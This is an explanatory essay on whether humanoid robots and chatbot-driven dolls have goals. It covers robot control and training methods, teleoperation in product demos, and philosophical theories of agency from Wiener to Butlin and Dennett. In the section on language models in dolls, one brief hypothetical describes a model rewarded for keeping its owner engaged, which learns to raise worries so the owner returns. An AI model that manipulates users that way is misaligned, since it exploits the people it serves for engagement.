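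Figure demonstrated Helix 02 by having a robot empty and reload a dishwasher for four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help. With both hands full, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure doesn't say in its announcement how many attempts it needed.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 runs on robot arms with simple grippers, some on tables and some on wheeled bases. It isn't a humanoid system, but it is useful here because people can read or view its intermediate steps. For the cup, a high-level policy would write a subtask such as "pick up the cup". A separate image generator, which the developers call a world model, then draws what the robot's cameras should show after that step succeeds. The action model receives both, plus the current camera images and a few labels. The labels specify the desired speed, a quality score that is always 5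 out of 5, and no mistakes.

The action model puts out 50 actions at a time, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot performs only the first 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newly computed batch, so if the cup tips over, up to half a second may pass before the movement takes account of it. The world model draws a new picture whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't. Finally, a simple feedback controller moves each joint to its target. In its standard form it sets the motor's turning force to

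$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q},$$

where $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ is the present angle, $\dot{q}$ is how fast the joint is turning, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed numbers. The first term closes the gap and the second prevents overshooting. The servos in a RealDoll neck do much the same job.

Google DeepMind's newest system uses a separate program for planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that works out the steps, passes them to a vision-language-action model and tracks progress until the task is done. Hansen and Xu add in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner can direct any vision-language-action model to carry out the movements, not only Google's. In Parada's example, someone asks Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf.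 The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Parada gives no success rate and concedes that the robots still need to get faster.

### Where a goal could be in all this

Everyone agrees that the cup is supposed to end up in the sink, but it is harder to find the part of the machine, if any, that represents this outcome.

| Possible location | Example | Who or what puts it there | Present while the robot works? |
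|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Put the cup in the sink" | The user | Yes, as text |
| A written subtask | "Pick up the cup" | A learned planner or a human coach | Yes, as text |
| A subgoal image | A picture of the cup in the gripper | An image generator | Yes, as a picture |
| The training reward | A penalty for every step before success | Engineers | Usually not |
| No separate place | Towel folding in Helix | Training on demonstrations | Only spread through the network |

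The robot receives the user's goal as a text instruction. Changing a few words gives the robot a different target, a little like turning the dial on a thermostat. No one has described π0.7 as having a standing preference for clean kitchens without an instruction.

A person may be supplying a robot's written subtasks, even when they look like the robot's own plan. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) reports that its robot got only part of the way when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but did much better when a person talked it through the job step by step. After several such sessions, the company used the coach's instructions to train the high-level policy, which could then generate the steps without the coach. The action model receives the same sort of sentence from the coach or the policy, so a visitor who saw "open the air fryer" on a screen couldn't tell which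 had produced it. Even the robot's own plan would derive from human commands.

The subgoal image comes closest to the goal in Russell and Norvig's goal-based agent, since it depicts a situation that doesn't exist yet. Ai and colleagues compare the action model's task, once it has the picture, to "inverse dynamics", in which the model infers which movement leads from the present view to the future one. So a represented outcome helps to select the action, which was not true of anything documented in the dolls. With the pictures, the robots also did better on unusual instructions, such as to pick up the object one would use to eat soup.

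But the system, as described, generates one image of a future result and acts to reach it, without comparing the value of several possible results. The image shows a good result because the generator was trained on images from the ends of recorded subtasks, not because the robot rated that result above another. π0.7 can also run without an image, which leaves this location empty. It therefore has only part of what goal-directed control requires, and only when it uses an image.

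According to Parada, Google's planner, ER 2, can tell when a task has ended and correct itself if a step fails. To do this, it has to compare the current scene with some description of the finished job, much as a thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set value, though ER 2's target is much more detailed. The announcement is weak evidence of how well this works, and it doesn't explain how the model makes the comparison internally.

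Some systems may have no separate component that holds a goal. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a model that picks towels from a pile, returns the extra one if it has grabbed two, and adjusts its folding to how the towel lies. The model maps images and words directly to movements, without any explicit representation of objects. The result is usually a neatly folded towel, but no line of code or stored picture specifies that result. The announcement doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the network contains a pattern that works as a representation of the folded towel, or a great many links from how a towel looks to how the hand should move.

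### Training on the robot's own attempts

Imitation has a ceiling, because a robot that only copies its demonstrators will at best do as well as they did. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence let an earlier model practise. The robot attempts a task, such as folding a shirt, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. From these marks the developers compute a reward for every step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$:

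$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. The best way to score well is to succeed quickly.

A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict from the camera images how much reward is still to come. For an attempt that is going to succeed, this is just minus the number of steps left. The developers then judge each action by whether things went better than predicted over the next $N$ steps:

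$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps when the robot takes hold of a sleeve, so $V = -300$. Fifty steps later, the shirt is flat and the function predicts 200 more. Then $A = -50 - 200 + 300 = 50$, so the robot has saved fifty steps. If the sleeve has slid off the table instead and the prediction has risen to 320, then $A = -50 - 320 + 300 = -70$.

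The developers then label each action with the words "Advantage: positive" if its $A$ is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. They always label corrections from a human operator as positive. They train the model to imitate all of the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, they always give it the positive label, so it imitates the better actions from its own past and any human corrections.

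On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour and cut failures roughly in half. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues also tested practice without an operator's corrections, running two rounds of 300 attempts each on folding T-shirts and shorts. The robots ended up completing 50% more per hour. In box assembly, however, output fell after the first round and reached about twice its original level only after the second.

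The team laid out an orange T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. Plain imitation would have required someone to demonstrate the correct fold, but here the robot learned which of its own movements to keep from their results.

None of the dolls' makers describes learning like this, and it is a real difference in how the behaviour comes about. Still, people label the attempts, reset the scene after each one and step in when things go badly wrong. The learning also happens in batches. Between rounds the robot runs a frozen policy, so dropping one shirt doesn't change how it folds the next. The value function is used to label the training data, and the working robot doesn't need it. Whether a history of reward is enough to give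 the robot a goal of its own depends on what one thinks a goal requires.

A robot's training history can also be hard to detect afterwards. π0.7 learned by imitating recordings that included π\*0.6's practice sessions, with labels for speed and quality. Ai and colleagues found that this general model performed about as well as the specialists trained by reinforcement learning, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. So two robots could fold shirts equally well even if one had learned from its own results and the other had copied it.

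### Who is steering in factories and homes

Factory work usually combines several of the four methods. A learned policy handles the walking, and the job itself can be a programmed sequence when the same crate arrives at the same spot all day. Vision-language-action models are beginning to handle objects that vary. Figure, for example, showed Helix 02 picking metal parts from its own factory out of a cluttered box. Parada writes that most robots of all kinds are still pre-programmed or teleoperated for narrow, repetitive tasks. There isn't much humanoid factory work to observe yet. Agility Robotics, which Nexithon Technologies credits with the longest commercial record in humanoids, had three robots at its flagship customer and took in only $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

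Robots in home demonstrations run on vision-language-action models, teleoperation, or a mixture, and the videos seldom make clear which. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten makers' videos in October. Three were labelled as autonomous, all from Figure. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and Token Runner could not check the last, from 1X, because it had no captions. None had a label showing when a person was steering. A missing label doesn't prove that a person was steering, but without one, a smooth performance in a kitchen is weak evidence of what the robot can do on its own.

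NEO, the home humanoid from 1X, is the clearest case, because the company sells human help as part of the product. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, NEO is supposed to open doors, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely, and the session also helps to train it. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that when the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in 2025, its reporter saw no autonomous actions.

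That test is now a year old, and robot models have improved a lot since. But when 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in light bulbs and picking grapes in July 2026, engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely, according to a Wired interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). 1X has announced that NEO is starting to learn on its own, which could mean anything from training on recordings of NEO at work to the reward-based practice that Physical Intelligence describes. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the first private customers should get their robots by the end of 2026. Independent evidence from ordinary homes may therefore follow soon.

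The better figures on how often people help robots come from robots that aren't humanoids. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its models with paying customers. One, Weave Robotics, folds laundry in San Francisco. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that Weave's robot works autonomously 92% of the time, so a person is in control for nearly five minutes of every hour. Adding Weave's own data to the model's early training halved interventions per load. The other company, Ultra, packs online orders and showed a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is also a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, a remote worker was in control for about 17 minutes. Ultra chose which shift to show, so an average day may well be worse.

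Such percentages make the human part sound smaller than it is, because remote workers take over at the moments that would show whether the robot tends to reach the right result despite disturbance. At Weave they step in to get the folds presentable, and at Ultra they step in when the model has trouble. During those minutes, the persistence belongs to the robot and the person together. When a customer sees a dropped shirt return to the table, a remote worker may be controlling the robot. This division also shifts over time because Ultra uses its interventions as training data, so the next model may be able to handle alone the problems that a person handles this month.

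## Theories of what makes a goal the machine's own

When a remote worker helps a robot pick up a dropped shirt, part of the aim comes from the worker. Even when the robot manages alone, other people chose the task and decided what counts as a folded shirt. Whether the robot has a goal of its own depends on what owning a goal requires, and theories differ widely. On one view, a machine need only correct its own errors. Others require that it learned from the results of its actions, or that it keeps itself in existence as a living thing does. Several humanoids correct errors and a few have learned from results, but none keeps itself in existence.

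### Purpose as the correction of error

The feedback theory grew partly out of gunnery. During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns, as *The Engineering of Purpose*, a book chapter on feedback control, recounts. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then proposed that some machines have purposes in the same sense as animals. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They judge this from outside, by comparing what goes into an object with what comes out, and they ignore how it works inside. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

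1. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses an end. The drinker does not choose which muscles contract, or in what order.
2. To reach an end, a system needs some signal from it. In negative feedback, the error that remains at each moment controls the next movement.
3. Some machines steer themselves in this way, such as a torpedo that seeks its target.
4. So these machines have a purpose in their own working, and not only in the plans of whoever built them.

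Many machines fail this test. A clock runs regularly, but its hands do not move toward a final position. A person can use a gun for a purpose but can equally well fire it at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues also count some behaviour as purposeful even though no feedback guides it along the way, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which ends before the sight of the frog could correct it.

Their best evidence is that machines and some patients with brain damage miss their targets in similar ways. Suppose a machine turns towards a moving light and overshoots. The signal to turn back is now stronger, so the machine overshoots further the other way, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. When some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the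 water spills. Robot arms are also prone to overshooting, so the joint controller in π0.7 includes a term that slows a fast-moving joint.

The same fault appears in patients and machines, which is good evidence that both use feedback but weaker evidence that feedback is what makes a movement purposeful. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a thesis on purpose in living things, describes a criticism by the philosopher Hans Jonas. He thought the example counted against this second claim, because the tremor is a failure only if the patient wants to drink, and the patient still wants to drink while the feedback goes wrong.

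### Taylor's roulette wheel

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) notes that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. His best-known counterexamples, which Nahas recounts, are a roulette wheel with a weight added and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. The wheel now tends to stop in one place, and the clock's hands stop in a definite relation to an event. Both reach a final condition, so under the definitions both would have acquired a purpose.

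Taylor also raised the problem of goals that are absent from the surroundings. In an older example from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, someone hunts for a pin in a room that has none, so there is no object to send back signals.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, without Bigelow. Their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complains that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper. According to Nahas, they made a partial concession on the roulette wheel by adding *passive* purposeful behaviour to their classification, with the weighted wheel and a compass needle as examples. They still held that an observer should be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without studying or speculating about the structure of whatever performs it.

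*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes the example they used to defend this, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering instead of a human driver. It makes none for the man, since he should jump either way. He can use the intentional stance, predicting the car's behavior as if it wanted to hit him, without knowing who or what is steering.

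This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two cars must move for entirely different kinds of reason. But if the roulette wheel has a purpose, almost everything does. The narrower idea of behaviour under negative feedback is easier to defend. A stopped clock does nothing if someone moves its hands. The weighted wheel is a harder case because it swings back after a nudge, with a force that depends on how far it has turned, but it uses only the energy that the nudge put in. A servo in a robot's neck opposes a nudge with energy from its own supply, which makes its behaviour active in the sense that Rosenblueth and colleagues had already defined in 1943. The version of the idea worth applying to robots therefore requires a machine that uses its own energy to reduce an error.

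### Touch sounds and balance

A recording that plays when someone presses a doll's hip fails this test because its rule has no condition to reach, and so no error to reduce. Once the recording starts, it plays to the end whether the user moves closer, backs away or leaves the room, and the next press repeats the process. It also lacks the kind of aim the snake has when it strikes at the place where it saw the frog.

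The invented doll with the counter can form a positive feedback loop with its user. When the doll says "Don't stop," the user may touch it again, which raises the count and makes the doll say "Don't stop" more often. Each round pushes the count further in the same direction until it reaches its limit. Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude positive feedback because it adds to the signal without correcting anything.

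A simple balance controller passes this test easily. It measures how far the robot leans from upright and turns the ankles with a force that grows with the lean, so a four-degree lean gets about twice the correction of a two-degree lean, and an upright robot gets none. The learned balance networks in recent humanoids contain no formula an engineer could read, but the test concerns only inputs and outputs, so they also pass if the robot stays up when pushed.

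In a doll with a chatbot, the neck motors and any heating pass the test for the same reason. The voice is harder to judge. When an owner complains that a reply missed the point, the language model may produce a better one, which reduces the error, but the owner is the one measuring and reporting that error.

Teleoperation causes more trouble for the feedback theory. When a remote worker guides a humanoid's arm, the feedback loop runs from the cameras through the worker's eyes and hands to the motors. Jonas illustrated the problem with a ship. If an automatic device replaces the pilot, the theory implies that the purpose belongs to the whole assembly of sensors, rudder and hull. By the same reasoning, a human pilot and the ship would form one purposive whole, yet hardly anyone doubts that the purpose is the pilot's. Jonas thought the theory failed to distinguish between serving a purpose and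 having one.

Feedback is enough to give a humanoid a minimal goal, such as staying on its feet. But if somebody changes a joint's target angle from 30 degrees to 60, the motor will hold the new angle just as firmly, and the machine will have lost nothing by the change. The feedback theory doesn't explain why either angle should be the robot's own standard of success and not just a number an engineer typed in.

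### Dretske's bird

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, thought that learning could fill this gap. On his view, an action is behaviour that a thought governs, and the thought gets its control over the behaviour through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that Dretske placed on an output of type $B$:

1. The system has internal states of some type $R$ that correlate with a feature of the environment, $E$.
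2. The system learns to produce $B$ when it is in an $R$-state.
3. It learns this partly because $R$-states correlate with $E$.

A bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. When the bird first comes across red pellets, it pecks at them, among other things, as it explores. The pellets taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. Without the correlation between the state and red pellets, pecking in that state would not have brought food, and the connection would not have formed. So the correlation is part of why the bird now pecks. Dretske thought that the state in this way comes to represent the pellets, as a very simple belief, and that the bird acts because of what it believes.

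A thermostat meets only the condition about correlation. Its internal state correlates with low temperatures, but its builder connected that state to the heater. A doll's touch rule fails for the same reason. The "hip, pressed" signal correlates well with presses on the hip, but a programmer linked it to the recording.

In 1993 Dretske went further and argued that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this strange, since Dretske had written about learning in artificial networks. The argument is even stranger now, because engineers design a network's architecture and leave nearly all of its behaviour to training.

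### The image classifier and the game player

Butlin, a philosopher then at Oxford, thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, the network receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. A program then compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the network a little. After enough pictures, an internal pattern might correlate with pandas and, because of that correlation, come to produce the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. But it doesn't pursue goals, because, like a heart, it has a function without being an agent.

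He contrasts it with DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. Nobody tells DQN the correct move. It learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total score it can expect after making move $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, it shifts the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the change in the score, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best move available there, and $\gamma$ is a number that makes later points count for less.

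Imagine a game with a coin and a key. Taking the coin scores 1 point and ends the round. Taking the key scores nothing but lets the player open a chest, which scores 10 points and also ends the round. All the estimates start at zero, and suppose the system makes each correction in full. The first time it takes the key, the estimate for doing so stays at zero because the estimate for opening the chest is still zero. It then opens the chest, and that estimate rises to 10. The second time it takes the key, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, the formula gives $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, so the estimate for taking the key rises to 9 although the key itself scored nothing. The coin can earn only 1 point, so from then on the system prefers the key because it leads to the chest.

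Butlin amends Dretske's account by requiring that the learning be sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs must influence the learning, and the learning must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet's training couldn't meet this condition, because answering "panda" has no effect on which picture comes next. On his account, meeting the condition is necessary and sufficient both for being an agent and for having goals.

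Some systems that look like agents fail this test. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, known as a bandit problem, learns from results, but pulling one lever doesn't change the choice it faces next. A satellite navigation unit also fails, because it searches a map that programmers supplied and learns nothing. This result is odd, since the unit's choice of route is goal-directed control in the ordinary technical sense. Butlin explicitly says that he isn't trying to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, and he attributes goals to DQN even though its behaviour might well count as habitual.

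Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, proposes that reinforcement learners that search forward through a model of their environment can reasonably count as acting for reasons. π0.7 produces a picture of a single future result, which falls short of that kind of search.

### Copying an agent

One objection is that engineers can train a second network to imitate a reinforcement learner once it has a good policy. If the copy is perfect, the two will do the same thing in every situation, so it seems arbitrary to say that only one of them has a goal.

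Butlin accepts that the original and the copy behave alike, but he denies that the copy is an agent because he thinks agency depends on a system's history. The original learned from the consequences of its moves, while the copy learned only by having each output compared with a target answer. The value of a move therefore explains the copy's behavior only indirectly, through its influence on the training data.

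This matters for humanoids because most of them learn to handle objects by imitation. On Butlin's account, the person who steered the robot's arm to the sink had a goal, but the robot doesn't, even if it reaches the sink every time. Butlin doesn't discuss humanoids, but his account gives fairly clear answers for most of the systems described so far.

| System | Where its behaviour came from | An agent on Butlin's account? |
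|---|---|---|
| Touch recordings in a doll | A programmer | No |
| Dancing from a file of joint angles | An engineer or a recorded dancer | No |
| Helix 2.5 folding towels | Human and robot data | No, if it only learned to imitate |
| A balance network | Reward over many simulated steps | Yes |
| π\*0.6 folding shirts | Imitation, then practice with rewards | Yes |
| π0.7 folding shirts | Imitation, including of π\*0.6's practice | Probably not |

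The balance network qualifies because each command changes the posture from which the next one starts. A simulated robot that falls typically loses the reward it could have earned in the rest of the attempt, so training favours taking a small step now to prevent a fall a second later. The finished network no longer learns, but Butlin holds that a frozen policy still produces actions because the right kind of learning explains them. A humanoid can therefore be an agent when it keeps its balance but not when it fetches a cup.

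π\*0.6 is less straightforward, because the last stage of its training is imitation. But the robot imitates its own attempts, and the advantage labels on them come from a calculation that, over a single step, has the same form as DQN's, without the discount. The practice in rounds also resembles an older method called Monte Carlo control. There a system follows one fixed policy many times, averages the reward that came after each action, and then switches to the better actions. Butlin accepts that Monte Carlo control is enough for agency, so he should accept π\*0.6 as well. The robot that stopped folding the orange T-shirt with its collar facing down did so because of the results of its own movements.

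π0.7 learned partly from recordings of that practice and folds about as well. As a copy it shouldn't qualify. However, its recordings carry labels for speed and quality, which contain some information about how attempts turned out, and nothing in Butlin's definition requires the attempts to be the system's own. Someone could therefore use the same definition to argue that π0.7 is an agent after all. Whichever answer is right, it turns on how engineers prepared the training data, and it would be no help to an owner who wants to know what the robot will do with a shirt.

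### Swampman and copied robots

Swampman is a standard thought experiment for testing theories that depend on history. An exact replica of a living adult human forms by chance in a swamp. He walks and talks like anyone else but has never learned anything. On Butlin's account, he would not immediately be an agent, and Butlin thinks this is correct.

Many people will find it hard to believe that Swampman, a copy of a person formed by chance, has no goals because he has no history of learning. He would go to a tap when he was thirsty and try another if it was dry. The best defence of the view is a comparison with biological functions. If a lump of tissue formed by chance and happened to pump blood, pumping would not be its function, because no process had selected it for pumping, so it couldn't malfunction by stopping. In the same way, a history of learning provides a standard by which an action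 can succeed or fail. The comparison works quite well for the tissue but is less convincing for Swampman, because he would surely be annoyed by the dry tap.

Robot companies create a milder version of the problem whenever they train one network and copy it to a thousand robots. Most of those robots have never practised anything. Unlike Swampman, they got their networks from earlier training, and Butlin would presumably count each robot as an agent if the original was one. His view then implies that copying the numbers in a network preserves agency, while training another network to imitate its behaviour does not. He can explain the difference, because copying a file involves no further learning, whereas an imitator gets its policy from training that took no account of results. This is consistent, but it makes agency depend on how a robot's network was trained, which neither its owner nor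 an observer could discover without the company's records.

### Why can't a designer do what learning does?

Daniel Dennett asked Dretske a different question. If an internal state has to control behaviour because of what it correlates with, why must learning set up that control, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection? The quick answer is that plants and thermostats would then be agents. Butlin calls this answer unsatisfying, and it does seem to assume what it should prove. He suggests that Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy, as independence from the designer's knowledge, might supply a better answer, but he accepts Dretske's learning requirement without fully defending it.

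Robots make Dennett's question more pressing, because designers are involved whether or not the machine learns. A programmer gives a doll the line "Don't stop" in the hope that users will keep touching it, and the engineers at Physical Intelligence decide that a folded shirt earns a reward. People set both aims, but the two machines acquired their means of achieving them differently. The programmer chose the doll's line, which stays the same even if it puts every user off, whereas the robot found its own exact movements for turning a collar the right way up. It kept those that worked, and it would have kept others if the fabric had been more slippery.

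So learning gives the robot a better claim to its means than to its ends. That may be enough for the goal to count as its own. The bird didn't choose to like the taste of the pellets either, but evolved to like it. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, then the bird has no goals of its own, and it is doubtful whether people have many.

It is harder to show that learning is *necessary*. Butlin mentions a robot programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze. Each turn is useful because of where it leads, but the robot has learned nothing and would get lost in any other maze. It seems reasonable not to count that robot as an agent. But a hand-written planner with a good map could handle thousands of mazes, and excluding it because a person wrote it looks more like a decision about how to use the word "agent" than a discovery about the planner. A history of reward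 is good evidence that a machine produces its outputs because of their effects, but a machine could probably come to do this without one.

### The language model in a doll

In 2022, Butlin also argued that language models such as GPT-3 were not agents. Developers had trained the basic versions of these models only to predict the next word of existing texts, and their guesses during training had no effect on what came next in the text. When such a model writes a reply, each word becomes part of its next input, so planning ahead would be useful, but its training never rewarded planning. Butlin thought a chatbot could still be an agent if it acted instrumentally, by predicting how a user would respond, evaluating where the conversation might go and using both to choose its words.

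In 2026, learning to predict text is normally only the first stage of training, and few people talk to a model that has had no further training. Developers next train the model to imitate good answers, which is more supervised learning, and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, and people or, more often, another network trained on human preferences score them. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer and reward a correct one. Many models also practise long tasks with tools. They run a command, read the output, choose the next command, and receive a reward if the task ends well.

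Training in which a model practices using tools clearly meets Butlin's condition. A command changes what the model reads next, and the reward depends on the whole sequence, just as it does when DQN picks up the key. Butlin's 2022 argument therefore doesn't apply to a model trained this way, and by his definition such a model is an agent.

Training on scores for single replies is more debatable, and it is more relevant to a doll. If each word counts as an output, then every word changes the next input, a score at the end rewards the sequence, and the model passes. If the whole reply counts as one output, the model makes one choice and gets one score, which is a bandit problem, and it fails. Butlin counts whole sentences as the outputs of translation programs that compare several complete sentences before choosing one, which favours the whole-reply reading. But chatbots usually produce their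 replies piece by piece and can't take back earlier words, so the word-by-word reading seems to fit them better.

A doll that runs on ChatGPT, as some of WMDoll's do, may therefore contain an agent in Butlin's sense, but the agent's goals would not be the ones it talks about. The doll may say that it longs to hold its owner's hand, but the model's training probably never rewarded holding hands. It rewarded things like replies that people rated highly and programs that ran. The model acquired those goals before anyone connected it to a doll, and other copies of it do unrelated work for other people. It did not acquire affection for a particular owner through this training, even if it is very good at expressing it.

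A company could change this by rewarding the model for keeping the doll's owner talking or subscribed, though none of the doll makers describes such training. Each reply influences what the owner says next, so the model could learn to raise a worry one day that brings the owner back the next. On Butlin's account, that model would have a goal concerning its owner, but the goal would be to keep them engaged, even by worrying them.

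The answer may be different again for a robot whose owner runs a small model on their own computer, as Realbotix allows. Developers often train small models to reproduce the answers of a large one, a process called distillation. If that was the small model's only training after text prediction, it is in the same position as the copy of a game player. An owner who switched to it from the large model could be replacing an agent with a non-agent, and might notice only slightly duller replies.

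### Keeping oneself in existence

The most demanding theory starts from living things. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue in *Defining Agency* that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, initiate some of its interactions with them, and regulate this activity by a norm that arises from its own need to continue. A bacterium's chemistry, for example, produces the membrane that holds that chemistry together. The bacterium swims towards sugar and dies if it keeps swimming the wrong way.

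The feedback theory didn't explain how success or failure could make a difference to the system itself. The argument here is that they can only if the system's existence depends on what it does, and that otherwise the goal isn't the system's own. More sugar is better than less for a bacterium, whatever an observer thinks, but a motor is no better off at 30 degrees than at 60. A robot will go on existing whether or not the cup reaches the sink, so by this argument the goal belongs to someone else.

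Jonas held a similar view. "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal," he wrote, in a passage that Nahas quotes. An organism has to keep taking in material and energy to remain what it is, whereas a stone lasts without doing anything. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon compared organisms with crystals. A crystal also builds itself up, from a supersaturated solution, but it uses up the conditions for its own growth, while an organism keeps renewing them. He also thought that stability is only a means for living things, which reorganise themselves when circumstances change, while a self-correcting machine only returns to its set value.

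Battery charging is the closest that present robots come to this. A humanoid that stops work when its battery falls to 15 per cent and walks to its charger behaves much like a hungry animal looking for food, and it passes the feedback test. But a robot that fails to reach its charger will work again when someone plugs it in a month later, whereas a mouse that finds no food for a month will have died and begun to decay. Charging preserves the robot's ability to work but hardly affects whether the robot exists. It also doesn't make or repair any of the robot's parts, so charging alone doesn't satisfy the theory. Most dolls can't even charge themselves, because somebody has to connect the cable.

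A robot that detected a worn joint and fitted a spare would be a harder case. The spare would come from a factory, but animals also depend on things they can't make, such as the vitamin C that people have to get from food. If the robot also made its own spares, it would be even harder to say what it lacked. A machine can therefore meet the requirement to different degrees, although no doll or humanoid now on sale meets much of it.

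Critics can reply that this theory makes agency biological by definition, since it rules out goals in machines by requiring something that only living things do. Butlin leaves such accounts aside because they focus on biology. Defenders can fairly answer that they require a particular kind of organisation, not a particular material, so a metal machine that really did produce and preserve itself would qualify.

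This answer doesn't show that having goals requires self-maintenance. A hospital patient who depends on machines for breathing and feeding still wants to see the grandchildren. Salmon swim up a river to spawn and then die there. A defender could say that the patient's cells still maintain themselves, and that an animal has to stay alive before it can aim at anything else. But that only makes self-maintenance a condition under which animals came to have goals. It doesn't follow that having a goal consists in maintaining oneself, or that a machine couldn't come to have goals in some other way.

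Nahas holds that an agent pursues a way of life, not just survival, and that its many activities fit together over a life cycle. He also holds that the functions of artefacts depend on the goals of agents. By that standard, the doll with a chatbot is a poor candidate for agency. Its neck motor holds an angle and its language model continues a conversation, but neither contributes to a life of the doll's own. A humanoid's activities do fit together, since it keeps its balance to reach the cup and reaches the cup to clear the table. But clearing the table is part of the owner's life, and how well the robot balances doesn't depend on whether it clears the table or makes a mess.

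## Testing by observation: does a goal or a rule predict better?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that if people can reliably predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, it really has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing further to find out. On this view, an observer can look for a robot's goal by checking whether a goal predicts its behaviour better than a rule does. The observer doesn't need to know how engineers trained the robot or whether its activities add up to a life of its own, neither of which would be clear from watching it in a living room for a few hours.

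### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett published an early version of the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three strategies for predicting behavior. An observer taking the physical stance predicts from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook can predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer taking the design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

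The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time, and Dennett thinks it also works on chess computers and clams. It even works on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler as soon as it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett is half joking, but he is willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. Even attributing those beliefs claims too much, because nothing in the device is specific to heat, and it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody wired it to different parts.

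Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear for complaints, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that it could do unchanged, so its internal states are more clearly about this room and its warmth. He finds no point at which real beliefs suddenly appear. A doll's touch controller is near the bottom of this scale, since its "hip, pressed" signal would work just as well in a doorbell. A humanoid that finds a cup with its cameras and corrects its grip is much higher.

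The intentional stance seems to work on everything. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we predict that it will stay put, and it does. He rules the lectern out because everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. So a goal has to predict something about a machine's behaviour that a simpler description would miss, and *True Believers* contains no method for measuring that.

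### Agents and devices in a grid world

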